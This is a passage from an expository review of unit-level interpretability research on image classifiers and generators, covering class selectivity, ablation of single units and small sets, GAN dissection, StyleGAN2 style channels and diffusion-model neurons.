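The early rise in selectivity came within the first 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the first pass through the training data. By the end of training, average class selectivity was about 0.7 in the last of the network's four groups of layers, 0.4 in the third, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two. Two smaller ResNets, with 18 and 34 layers, settled at similar values, but the early peak appeared only in their last two groups.

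Ranadive and colleagues suspected that the early peak arises because a new network behaves almost like a single linear layer. A feature that predicts the class in an early layer could then pass nearly unchanged to the output, helped by the ResNet's shortcut connections. They used centered kernel alignment to measure how similar the activations in early layers were to those in late layers. The similarity was high for the first few epochs and then fell to a low level. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that one change caused the other.

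To test whether the peak matters, they trained networks with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos introduced this method. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty, α = −20, only to the first three groups of layers, because selectivity is known to be necessary in the last group.

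Applying the penalty from the start of training reduced accuracy throughout. When the penalty began after five epochs, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty, even though Leavitt and Morcos had found much weaker penalties very harmful when applied from early on. Starting it after one, two, three or four epochs was also nearly harmless, so any benefit from selectivity in these layers comes mainly during the first epoch. Rewarding selectivity early in training also made performance worse.

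Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training, but another of their experiments suggests that missing the early peak delays learning without ruling out good accuracy later. When they penalised selectivity for the first four epochs and then removed the penalty, the network caught up by epoch 20. It may have gone through its selective phase late, after the penalty ended. When they kept the penalty on for all 60 epochs, the network never recovered.

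They looked at individual classes in only one test, which counted how often the network predicted each class. Both penalising and rewarding selectivity made the network predict a few classes too often at first, but the effect faded after several epochs. Their ablations measured only overall accuracy, so the evidence that the surviving selective units are leftovers is incomplete. The bed unit shows that a unit can have almost no effect on overall accuracy and still be important to one or two classes, and some of the selective units in the early layers of a ResNet-50 may be like that.

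### Single units in newer vision models

Work on more recent models has mostly moved from ablating single units to estimating how much each unit contributes to an output. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) examines a 12-layer vision transformer from CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches images with text. A neuron's second-order effect is its influence on the final image representation through later attention layers, which move information between positions. Only neurons in fairly late layers had significant second-order effects, each on less than 2% of the images. Averaging over all images tends to hide such narrow effects, although the images a neuron affects need not belong to the same class.

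*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces which neurons in successive layers contribute most to a model's answer for a given image. In ViT-B-16, another vision transformer, certain neurons in each layer appeared repeatedly for images of the same class.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) is one of the few recent works to ablate single units. It tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, and found no effect on accuracy. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations had linked five neurons in one layer to the reliability of its answers. Ablating any one of the five, or clamping it at an extreme value (+100 or −100), left accuracy at 54.5%. The test had 200 questions, so it could not have detected an effect smaller than half a point. These neurons were also not tied to any class of image, so the result has little bearing on units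 like the one for beds.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each channel in ResNet-50 raised or lowered the network's top score for each of 50,000 ImageNet images. It uses integrated gradients, a method that divides an output score among a layer's units so that the shares add up to the score. A unit's share depends on both how active it is and how later layers use that activity.

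At every depth, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and the concentration increased towards the output. Many channels that were active for an image therefore contributed little to the answer. Some active channels contributed against it, which neither class selectivity nor IoU can reveal, because both are calculated from activations alone. In early layers, a channel that contributed strongly towards the answer at some positions in the image usually contributed strongly against it at others, but this link weakened in later layers. Melander and colleagues also identified sets of channels that tended to contribute together, without using the class labels, and these sets matched individual classes more closely than single channels did.

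## Removing small sets of units from an image classifier

A single unit rarely carries all the evidence for a class, so removing one unit doesn't show how many the class depends on. To find out, researchers have to remove several together, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. For example, a layer of 256 units contains about 8.8 billion sets of five.

Zhou and colleagues ran a separate greedy search for each of the 365 classes, in conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places. Each search removed the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most, then the unit whose removal lowered it most with the first one gone, and so on. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The intact network was right 50.6% of the time, so ten of the layer's 256 units accounted for most of its success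 on a typical class. Removing random sets of units made a negligible difference.

Chance inflates these figures, as it does the maximum class accuracy drop. Each step picks the most damaging of about 250 units, and a few points due to chance at each of ten steps could add up to a sizeable part of the 40 points. Zhou and colleagues describe a single set of held-out images, so they probably used the same images to choose the units and to measure the damage. Comparison with the random sets doesn't correct for this, because those units weren't chosen for the damage they did.

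### Twenty units for ski resorts

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing units on one set of images and testing their removal on another. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they removed one unit at a time and ranked the units by how much the network's performance on that class dropped on the training images. They then removed sets of units from the top or bottom of the ranking and tested the network on 100 held-out photographs per class.

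This ranking is simpler than a greedy search, but it may miss some of the most damaging sets because units that can compensate for each other's loss may all rank low.

The four most important units for the class "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from everything else, where guessing scores 50%, and its accuracy over all 365 classes, where guessing scores 0.27%.

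| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing twenty units reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes almost to chance, but barely changed its overall accuracy. With only those twenty units kept, the network could still recognize ski resorts nearly as well as before, but it lost almost all its ability to name the other scenes.

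Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the ski resort experiment for every class. On average, removing a class's top 20 units lowered its score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Removing the other 492 is a better control than removing random units because it takes out nearly the whole layer. Removing some of the least important units could even raise a class's score, perhaps because those units mainly supported rival classes.

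### What a score near 50% means

The scores for single classes need some care. Of the 36,500 held-out photographs, only 100 show ski resorts, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would be right about 99.7% of the time on the question of whether a photograph shows one. A balanced score prevents this by giving the two kinds of photograph equal weight. The usual formula is:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of ski resort photographs accepted + share of other photographs rejected)

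A network that never outputs "ski resort" classifies every ski resort image incorrectly and every other image correctly, so it scores ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%. A network that always outputs "ski resort" also scores 50%.

Bau and colleagues describe the task in words, as a balanced two-way choice between one class and all the others. We can convert their scores into numbers of photographs if we assume that they averaged the share of ski resorts accepted and the share of other photographs rejected, which is the usual formula, and that they counted a photograph as accepted when "ski resort" was the network's top answer out of 365. The intact network makes about 17,000 mistakes spread over 365 possible answers, so it wrongly answers "ski resort" for only a tiny share of the other photographs and rejects nearly all of them. A score of 81.4% would then mean that the network recognised about 63 of the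 100 ski resorts. It would have recognised about 28 without the top four units and about 7 without the top twenty.

A score near chance most likely means that the network now rarely outputs the class, but the network may still have information about the class. Suppose a photograph gives "ski resort" a score of 12 and its nearest rival 10. If removing the snow unit lowers the "ski resort" score to 9, the network gives the wrong answer, although it still ranks "ski resort" above the other 363 classes. According to the project page for *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), removing twenty units "can destroy the network's ability to detect a class". That is a fair description of the network's answers, but finding out what information remained would require training a new classifier on the activations of the other 492 units and testing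 whether it could identify ski resorts.

The same arithmetic explains how overall accuracy can stay so high. A fall from 53.3% to 52.6% is a net loss of about 250 correct answers on 36,500 photographs. Ski resorts account for about 56 of them. The other 200 or so are spread over 364 classes, an average of less than one photograph per class, though other snowy or mountainous scenes probably lost more than that.

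The 77.7% for the network with only twenty units left is harder to interpret, because a network that can detect little besides snow, mountains, houses and trees may label many other scenes "ski resort". If it gave that label to 90 of the 100 ski resorts and also to 35% of all other photographs, it would score 77.5%. The twenty units are therefore enough to separate ski resorts from most other scenes, but the reduced network could be making many more false identifications than the intact one.

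### Important units and interpretable units

Bau and colleagues chose units for their importance to a class, and only afterwards looked at what the units detected. The ski resort experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network's success on a class depends on a small part of the layer, but weaker evidence that selectivity makes a unit important. The labels of the top four units are consistent with selectivity mattering, but they cover only four units for one class.

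For each unit in the layer, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which it ranked among the four most important units, and compared this count with its IoU score from network dissection. Units that were important to many classes matched human concepts better than units that were important to only one class or none.

Part of this pattern could come from how IoU works. A unit's map covers 1% of all pixels, so a unit that perfectly detected something covering 0.1% of pixels could score at most 0.1. Units that detect rare things would then tend to score low and to matter to few classes, even if they were excellent detectors.

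Classes have to share their most important units. The top fours for 365 classes contain 1,460 places, but there are only 512 units, so the average unit is in the top four for almost three classes and in the top twenty for about 14. The twenty units that matter most for ski resorts must generally matter for other scenes too, and Bau and colleagues found that classes draw on different, overlapping combinations of units. Most of the important units were more active when the class they supported was present.

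Sharing on this scale is compatible with a small loss of overall accuracy. If the twenty ski resort units were each in the top twenty for about 14 classes, they would fill about 265 places in the top twenties of the other 364 classes. If the units were removed, those classes would lose an average of less than one top-twenty unit each.

A unit that serves many classes, like the tree unit described earlier, usually has low class selectivity, so the units that Morcos and colleagues warned about are not necessarily the ones with the clearest human labels.

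A unit's role can remain uncertain even when the unit has a clear label and removing it causes a specific deficit. In *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) describes a unit that is most active for people wearing hats. Removing it lowers accuracy on baseball fields and construction sites, which suggests that the network no longer detects caps and helmets. But network dissection labels the unit as the top part of a person, and detecting heads and shoulders might also help the network recognize those scenes. Bau calls such evidence "circumstantial" because nobody can directly check what a classifier detects once a unit is removed. He gives this as a reason for studying image generators, where the effect of removing a unit is visible in the picture.

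Bau and colleagues also studied adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. An attack that made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom weakened the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and strengthened those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose peak activation changed most were those most important to the original class and to the false one.

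### Choosing groups by what they respond to

The most direct test of selectivity is to choose units by their responses first, then measure the damage from removing them. Hayne and colleagues did this for groups of units in four ImageNet classifiers. For each class and layer, they divided the units into four equal bands by how much more active they were for that class than for others, then split each band into four equal groups by average activity over all images. They removed one of the resulting 16 groups at a time.

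The researchers measured damage by how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 possible answers. A near-chance score can be ambiguous, but the ranking distinguishes a class that slips from first place to second from one that falls far down the list. Removing the most selective and most active group of units did the most damage, generally by a wide margin. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing this group pushed "bookcase" down by almost 300 places on average. The effect varied a good deal, however. For "junco", a small bird, no group in any layer caused a fall of more than 60 places, and the layer just before the output mattered most.

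In AlexNet and VGG-16, few groups mattered apart from the most selective and active one. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing that group still did the most damage, but other groups also mattered. Hayne and colleagues tested 50 classes in AlexNet and only eight in each of the other networks, so the differences between networks are less certain than the common pattern.

They also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise the class from the activations of one group alone. Probes did equally well on groups that were selective for the class and groups that were much more active for everything else. This is reasonable, because a unit that is less active for bookcases than for other classes also helps identify bookcases. Yet removing the second kind of group had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class, so the network didn't depend on those units for it.

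Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, selected units using a method from neuroscience. The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and damage to such regions can impair recognition of one kind of thing but not others. Neuroscientists find these regions by showing people a standard set of pictures, called a localizer, and looking for areas that respond more to one kind of picture than to the rest. Prince and colleagues showed such pictures to a neural network and used a statistical test to identify face, body, scene and word units in every layer.

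The network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. Training rewarded it for giving similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph and for keeping the numbers in its output as independent of one another as possible. To test recognition, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of the finished network. On average, its five best guesses included the correct category for 61.5% of images.

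They then set all the face units throughout the network to zero and measured the change for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They repeated this for each of the other three kinds of unit. The sets were fairly large. In the first fully connected layer alone, 35.7% of the units qualified as selective for one of the four kinds, which is about 1,460 units if the layer had AlexNet's usual 4,096.

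ImageNet has no category for faces, but removing the face units severely reduced accuracy on several dog breeds and on objects that usually appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points, but it rose by 2.4 points when Prince and colleagues removed the scene units instead. They had identified the ten categories with one set of images and measured the losses with another, so luck in choosing the categories can't explain the contrast.

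Removing body units mainly impaired the classification of animals and clothing, while removing scene units impaired that of places and large objects. Removing word units affected padlocks, wallets and dust jackets, which often carry lettering, but also insects, which don't. Across all 1,000 categories, the damage from removing one kind of unit was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing another (average correlation 0.02).

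As a control, Prince and colleagues removed the same number of units from each layer as before, but chose them at random. The damage no longer differed meaningfully between categories. A specific deficit therefore depends on which units are removed, not just how many.

They could also predict which categories would be most affected, because the more strongly a category activated a set of units in the intact network, the more accuracy it tended to lose when they were removed. The correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57, so activation accounted for roughly a third of the variation. This agrees with what Hayne and colleagues found about strongly active groups. Prince and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises partly because the ReLU function passes on only positive activations. A unit that is inactive for a category already outputs zero, so setting it to zero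 changes nothing.

The relationship also held when fewer units were removed. The correlation was −0.54 with only the most face-selective 1% of each layer removed, and −0.60 with face units removed from a single late layer. These correlations reflect which categories suffered more than others, and they can be strong even if all the losses are small.

In another test, they removed the face units from only the first five layers and measured activity in the sixth. The sixth layer's response to faces fell sharply compared with its response to other pictures. So the face units in later layers depend at least partly on input from those in earlier layers.

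### Face units and retraining

Face recognition is a case where a whole task, not just a class, depends on part of a layer. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* that training alone can separate a network into parts that specialise in faces and in objects. They also found separation for other kinds of image, to varying degrees.

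Later experiments reuse the network from that work, a VGG-16 trained both to identify 1,714 people and to sort objects into 423 categories. *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025) defines the face units as the 20% of units in the last convolutional layer whose removal most impaired face recognition, and the object units as the 20% that mattered most for objects. If the layer has the usual 512 units, each set has about 100, five times as many as Bau and colleagues removed for one class.

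Removing the face units lowered accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%. (The paper reports a drop of 59.8 points, but these two figures differ by 62.1.) Removing the object units lowered accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%. Large losses are expected when researchers choose units for the damage their removal causes, so accuracy on the other task is more informative. Lado (2025) used the same network to compare measures of face selectivity, and chose it because removing its face units selectively impairs the face task.

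Even after the loss, the network identified faces far more accurately than chance, which is about 0.06%. Miao and Dobs then tested whether it could recover with retraining. In some runs they removed the units only at the start of retraining, so that they could return to use, while in others they kept the units at zero throughout.

In both cases, retraining on faces restored performance to its original level or higher. The network recovered even when the face units and the object units, together up to two fifths of the layer, stayed off permanently. The original network relied heavily on its face units, but it could learn to recognise faces without them. Ablation without retraining measures only how much a trained network relies on particular units, not whether the task requires them.

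When the removed units could return, the network often used them for their old purpose again. Removing the original object units after retraining damaged object recognition about as much as it had before retraining. The face units regained more of their old importance when the network retrained on both tasks than on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between the tasks pushes the network back towards its earlier arrangement.

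It is less clear what replaced the face units when they stayed off. Removing the object units from those networks still did similar damage to object recognition, and Miao and Dobs take this as a sign that the object units had not switched to faces. A more direct test would be to check whether removing the object units now damaged face recognition. Miao and Dobs did not identify which units had become selective for faces, so the recovered networks may have formed a new specialised group or spread face recognition over many units.

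## Removing and adding objects in image generators

Anyone can see what removing a unit from an image generator does, because the output is a picture. The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) builds that picture from random numbers, so its units act before there is any object, such as a tree, to detect.

A unit that is active where a tree will appear may predict the tree without helping to produce it. Bau and colleagues designed GAN dissection to test whether such units cause objects to appear. The method matches units to objects, forces the matched units off and on, and measures how the objects in the picture change. They applied it to several Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms.

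### Matching units to objects

The method starts by cutting the generator in two at a chosen layer. The first part, h, turns the random numbers z into the layer's activations r, and the second part, f, turns r into the picture x:

r = h(z), x = f(r)

The picture depends on z only through r, so r must contain everything needed to determine which objects will appear. The layer could either keep the information about trees in a few units or spread it over all of them.

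Bau and colleagues looked for candidate units by generating pictures, labelling the pixels with a segmentation model and scoring each unit by IoU, much as they had for classifiers. For each unit and object, GAN dissection picks the threshold that makes the unit's map most informative about where the object is, whereas the classifier work used a fixed cut-off at the top 0.5% or 1% of activations. The map can then cover about as much of the picture as the object does, which allows higher scores. One unit in a dining room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living room generator matched sofas with 0.29.

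The matched tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit wasn't tied to one pattern of pixels. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of 512 in the living room generator matched sofas.

Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human ones for 512 units in a living room generator. Between five and nine people described the image patches that activated each unit most. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method confidently labeled 154 of these units, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels as accurate. In one of the five failures, people saw sofas in the unit's twenty strongest images, while the automatic method found mostly ceilings across 1,000 images. A unit's strongest images may therefore not show what it usually responds to.

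What the units matched also varied with depth. In the living room generator, the first convolutional layer had almost no units that matched objects. Many appeared in layers 4 to 7, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. Most of the experiments below intervene in layer 4, where each unit's map is an 8 by 8 grid and each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture.

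### Forcing units off and on

To force a set of units U off, Bau and colleagues set their activations to 0 at chosen positions P in the grid. To force the units on, they set each one to a constant k, its average activation at places where the object appears. "On" therefore means roughly as active as the unit normally is where the generator is about to draw a door. All other activations in the layer keep their values, and the rest of the generator runs as usual:

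x_off = f(r, with the units U set to 0 at P)

x_on = f(r, with the units U set to k at P)

The average causal effect of the units on an object class c is the difference between the two results:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

Here s_c(x) is 1 where the segmentation model finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over random inputs and positions. Bau and colleagues divide by the object's usual coverage to compare rare objects with common ones.

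Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, but cover 60% with the units on and 4% with them off. The average causal effect is (0.60 − 0.04)/0.10 = 5.6. If turning the units off did nothing, the score would be (0.60 − 0.10)/0.10 = 5.0. A set of units can therefore earn a high score without being necessary for the object, so separate figures for removal and insertion are more informative than the combined score.

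Objects tended to depend on several units, so the method also has to find a good set. As with classifiers, there are far too many sets to try them all. Bau and colleagues instead gave every unit u a weight α_u between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly to intervene on it:

off: (1 − α_u) × r_u

on: α_u × k_u + (1 − α_u) × r_u

For a unit with an activation of 2, a k of 10 and a weight of 0.25, "off" gives 1.5 and "on" gives 4. Because the weights vary smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them in small steps, just as it adjusts a network's connections during training. It looks for the weights that minimise

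−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises large weights, which helps exclude units that add little. λ sets the balance between the terms. The search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit has a weight of 1. At the end, Bau and colleagues keep the twenty largest weights and set the rest to zero.

Most positions are uninformative when searching for the units that control a rare object. A door, for example, will never appear in most of the sky. Bau and colleagues therefore drew half of the training positions from places where the object was present and half from places where it was absent but would appear if every unit in the layer were set to k. Measuring effects only at these favourable positions would overstate them, so for the final measurements they ablated units across whole images and tested insertions at positions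 chosen uniformly.

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They took the twenty units with the highest IoU for an object and forced them on at their top-1% activation level. This tests concept selectivity more directly, because they chose the units only by how well they matched the object and then measured the units' effect on the generated images.

### Trees, windows and chairs

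The 2020 study turned off the 20 most tree-selective of the 512 units in one layer of a generator of church scenes. This reduced tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 random pictures. The trees became fewer and smaller, while the buildings stayed the same and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

When a tree was removed, the generator often drew the walls and windows of a plausible building behind it. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. The pictures don't quite establish that, because the later layers receive different input after the ablation and may compute the wall only then. But the other units in layer 4 must at least hold enough information to produce a wall that fits the rest of the church.

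In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested whether they could remove five kinds of object from the output of a conference-room generator. They used the weight search to find 20 units for each kind, ablated those units, and measured how many of the object's pixels this removed across 1,000 random pictures. Ablation removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

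How well ablation worked also depended on the kind of scene. Ablating 20 window units removed windows well from conference rooms, but bedroom windows were as hard to remove as conference tables. In some scenes the windows shrank or became fewer, and in others the generator replaced them with similar-looking objects such as paintings.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned to produce it as a required part of the scene. Nearly every conference room has chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. This is plausible, but the fixed limit of twenty units could also explain the difficulty. If a generator uses 60 units for chairs and 25 for curtains, removing twenty takes out a third of the chair units and most of the curtain units. The counts for dining tables and sofas show that common furniture can match many units. Removing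 the same share of each object's matching units, instead of twenty units each, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

All of these figures also depend on the segmentation model, which can make mistakes on distorted pictures. For example, when Bau and colleagues dissected an older, less realistic bedroom generator, the segmentation model labelled some units as matching sky, ground and buildings. Similarly, if an ablation turned a tree into a green smear, the tree might count as removed. This is less of a concern for the church scenes, which still looked realistic.

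### Doors on walls but not in the sky

Doors provide the best evidence on insertion. Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at a single position in the church generator's grid, and a new door usually appeared if the position was on a building. They imposed the same activations each time, but the doors differed in size, style and orientation to suit the wall. Bau and colleagues describe a heavy door in a big stone wall and a small curtained one in a hut. Forcing the units on at an existing door could make it larger.

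The 2020 version of the experiment tested every grid position in 10,000 pictures, for a total of 640,000 insertions, and counted the new door pixels. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but nearly impossible to add to a tree or the sky.

Both studies measured the effect of inserting doors, but not of removing them. *GAN Dissection* did use removal to help choose its door units, because the average causal effect includes it, but its door results test only the insertion half of Bau and colleagues' definition of a cause.

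Forcing the door units on produces a door if the rest of the layer is set up for a building, but nothing if it is set up for sky. The door units resemble unit A in the earlier example of a network that draws a tree only when A and B are both active.

To find where the door signal is lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed each feature map in the later layers, relative to the map's usual size. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By the last layer of features, it was larger for insertions near buildings than for insertions near trees or sky. Processing between layer 4 and the pixels therefore determines whether a door signal has a visible result, but Bau and colleagues did not establish how.

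The painting program GANPaint relies on these interventions. In one example, a user painted a dome onto a church, and the generator replaced the steeple with a dome that blended into the building. The program convincingly demonstrates that small sets of units control objects, but it is less reliable as a tool because a user who tries to paint a door in the sky will usually get nothing.

### Units that produce flaws

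Some generated pictures contain obvious flaws, or artifacts, and Bau and colleagues found units that cause these as well. For each unit, they looked at the ten pictures from a sample of 1,000 that activated it most strongly, and marked the unit if those pictures had visible flaws. This took about ten minutes and identified 20 of the 512 units in layer 4.

They judged the result by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real photographs, so a lower score is better. They also chose units automatically. For each unit, they computed the FID of the 10,000 pictures, out of 200,000, that activated it most, and then took the 20 units with the worst scores.

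| Units ablated | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 chosen by hand | 27.14 |
| 20 with the worst individual FID | 27.6 |
| All 30 units in either set | 26.1 |
| 20 chosen at random | 43.17 |

People's judgements agreed with the measurements. In a test with 1,000 pictures per method and 20,000 judgements, people found the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time. When random units were ablated instead, the figure was 49.9%, about what guessing would give.

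Bau and colleagues computed these FIDs on 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the artifact units, so the starting score of 43.16 is for pictures especially likely to have flaws. The improvement across all of the generator's output would be smaller. The comparison with random units is still fair because it uses the same kind of picture.

The sets chosen by hand and by score had only ten units in common, but removing either set helped about equally, and removing all 30 units helped only a little more. So neither set is uniquely responsible for the flaws. The ten shared units may cause most of the damage, or many units may contribute to the same flaws.

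Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found evidence that each kind of flaw involves several units. They hand-labelled pictures from Progressive GANs and judged 17% of churches, 39% of faces and 41% of bedrooms to be flawed. They then trained a classifier to recognise flawed pictures, used it to mark the flawed regions, and ranked units by how much their maps overlapped those regions (IoU). This avoided a weakness of the FID ranking, which had put one church unit fifth worst out of 512 even though the pictures that activated it looked natural.

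Ablating the top 20 units by either ranking left some flaws in place, including a hole in a church wall and a patch of wrong texture. The texture error went away when Tousi and colleagues picked out and ablated 15 units that all produced it, some of which the automatic rankings had missed. Ablating more of the ranked units also shrank the flaws, but it damaged the trees and the church, and the FID rose steeply.

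To fix this, the researchers weakened units instead of silencing them, and spread the correction over several early layers. In each of those layers, they scaled down the 20% of units with the worst scores, reducing the worst-scoring units most. This gave better FIDs on flawed pictures than removing 20 units from one layer, but it changes too many units to identify a single one responsible for a flaw.

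### How much a single unit controls

Nearly all of the effects measured in *GAN Dissection* came from sets of twenty units. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's project page, which assigns objects to individual units of the church generator: unit 365 draws trees, unit 43 domes, unit 14 grass and unit 276 towers.

Bau and colleagues fixed the number of units at twenty to compare objects and generators on equal terms, so it isn't an estimate of how many units a generator uses for each object. Ablating the top twenty tree units left almost half of the tree pixels in place. Trees kept shrinking as the researchers ablated larger sets, which suggests that many units contribute to generating them.

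A unit's activation can help predict whether an object appears in an image even if the generator can make the object without that unit. Bau and colleagues compared 800 generated kitchens in which a window filled more than 5% of the picture with 800 in which none did. A threshold on the peak activation of unit 314 distinguished the two groups with 78.2% accuracy. But the generator often produced large windows while the unit was inactive, so it has other ways to make them, whatever unit 314 contributes when active.

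Most units also lack a clear label. In the same layer of that generator, 67 of the 512 units (13%) had one: 19 matched whole objects, 41 matched parts of objects, six matched colours and one matched a material. Some of the others may respond to things that the segmentation model has no label for. In the living room generator, for example, one unit responded to the white bands above and below a letterboxed picture, but the automatic method gave it no confident label.

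*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for meaningful units without a list of words. It matches units across eight vision models, including three GANs, by correlating their activation maps on the same pictures. This typically revealed about 50 shared concepts, and several units in a generator often expressed the same one. When the researchers generated pictures to activate the unit for one concept, they found that it responded to the colour red, although the concept had looked like "hat".

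The same work used these units to move, enlarge or remove the objects they stood for in pictures, without setting any unit's value directly. It changed the units' activation map to the desired one, then searched for new random inputs that would make the generator produce that map. Every unit can change during this search, so the edited pictures tend to stay realistic. For the same reason, the pictures show that the units are useful for describing an edit, but not whether changing those units alone would produce it.

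### Single style channels in StyleGAN2

Later generators offered finer control. StyleGAN2 transforms its random numbers into a list of style parameters, each of which adjusts one feature map. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found that changing a single parameter, which they call a style channel, could often change one visible detail and little else.

A style channel is a scaling factor for a whole feature map, not an activation within it. In effect, it multiplies every position by the same amount, so a map with the values 0, 2 and 4 becomes 0, 3 and 6 when the scale rises from 1 to 1.5. GANPaint can switch on a unit where it was inactive, but a style channel can only strengthen or weaken a pattern the generator has already produced.

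For 1,000 pictures from each generator, Wu and colleagues nudged each channel, measured which pixels changed, and compared the affected area with regions such as hair or mouth. They classed a channel as local if one region was the most affected in a majority of the pictures, and at least twice as often as any other region.

| Generator | Channels that scale feature maps | Local channels | Share |
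|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

In the face generator, over a third of the local channels affected clothes and about a fifth affected hair. Some were very specific, with different channels controlling whether the ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. Not all local channels did something that a person could name. Among the ten most local channels for each part of the face, the researchers judged between four and ten to be meaningful, and they acknowledge that this is subjective.

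To find a channel for a given attribute, such as grey hair, Wu and colleagues compared portraits that had it with the generator's output in general. For each channel they computed how many standard deviations each portrait was from the overall average, and then

relevance = |mean of these differences| / their standard deviation

A channel whose mean in grey-haired portraits is 3 standard deviations above average, with a spread of 0.5, scores 6. A channel with the same mean but a spread of 3 scores only 1, because it is high in some grey-haired portraits and ordinary in others. This score measures selectivity, so the next step is to test whether selectivity predicts control.

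Wu and colleagues studied 26 facial attributes, using 1,000 strong examples of each and examining the 30 top-ranked channels by hand. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel did. Gender, black hair and grey hair each had exactly one controlling channel. Hairstyles such as bangs had several, each producing a different style. For the other ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", no single channel gave clean control.

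Two earlier methods push many parameters at once in a chosen direction. For the same change in gender, grey hair or lipstick, adjusting a single style channel changed other attributes less than these methods did. For instance, making hair grey with the earlier methods also aged the face.

These results come closer to one unit controlling one thing than GAN dissection did. StyleGAN2's design probably helps, since it has a separate parameter for every feature map. But the experiments show only that changing a channel is enough to alter an attribute such as grey hair, not that the channel is necessary to produce it. The scaled map also feeds into all the later layers, where many other units carry out the change.

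### Concept neurons in diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the usual image generators. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, normally guided by a text prompt. The same unit is therefore active many times per image, and researchers who ablate it usually do so at every step.

In this research, the word "neuron" does not always refer to a unit. *Cones* (2023) reports "concept neurons" that control particular subjects, but these are individual connection weights in the attention layers, which link the prompt to the picture. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan et al., 2025) starts with units in the feed-forward layers that respond to an unwanted concept, such as an artistic style or nudity, and then removes weights connected to them. Removing about 0.12% of all weights was enough to erase a concept, which would be 600,000 weights in a network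 of 500 million.

The clearest results for true single units concern memorised pictures. Some prompts make Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used text-to-image model, reproduce a training image almost exactly. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the units responsible in the layers that pass information from the prompt to the picture. For each memorised prompt they selected units whose activation was far outside its usual range:

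z = (activation for this prompt − average activation) / standard deviation

The researchers silenced units with a z-score above 5 or below −5. If the model still reproduced the image, they lowered the limit step by step and added the most active units in each layer. Then they switched the silenced units back on one at a time and kept only those whose return made the model copy the image again. For images that the model copied exactly, this last step cut the median number of units from 26.5 to 4, so most of the units that stood out for a prompt were not needed to trigger the copy.

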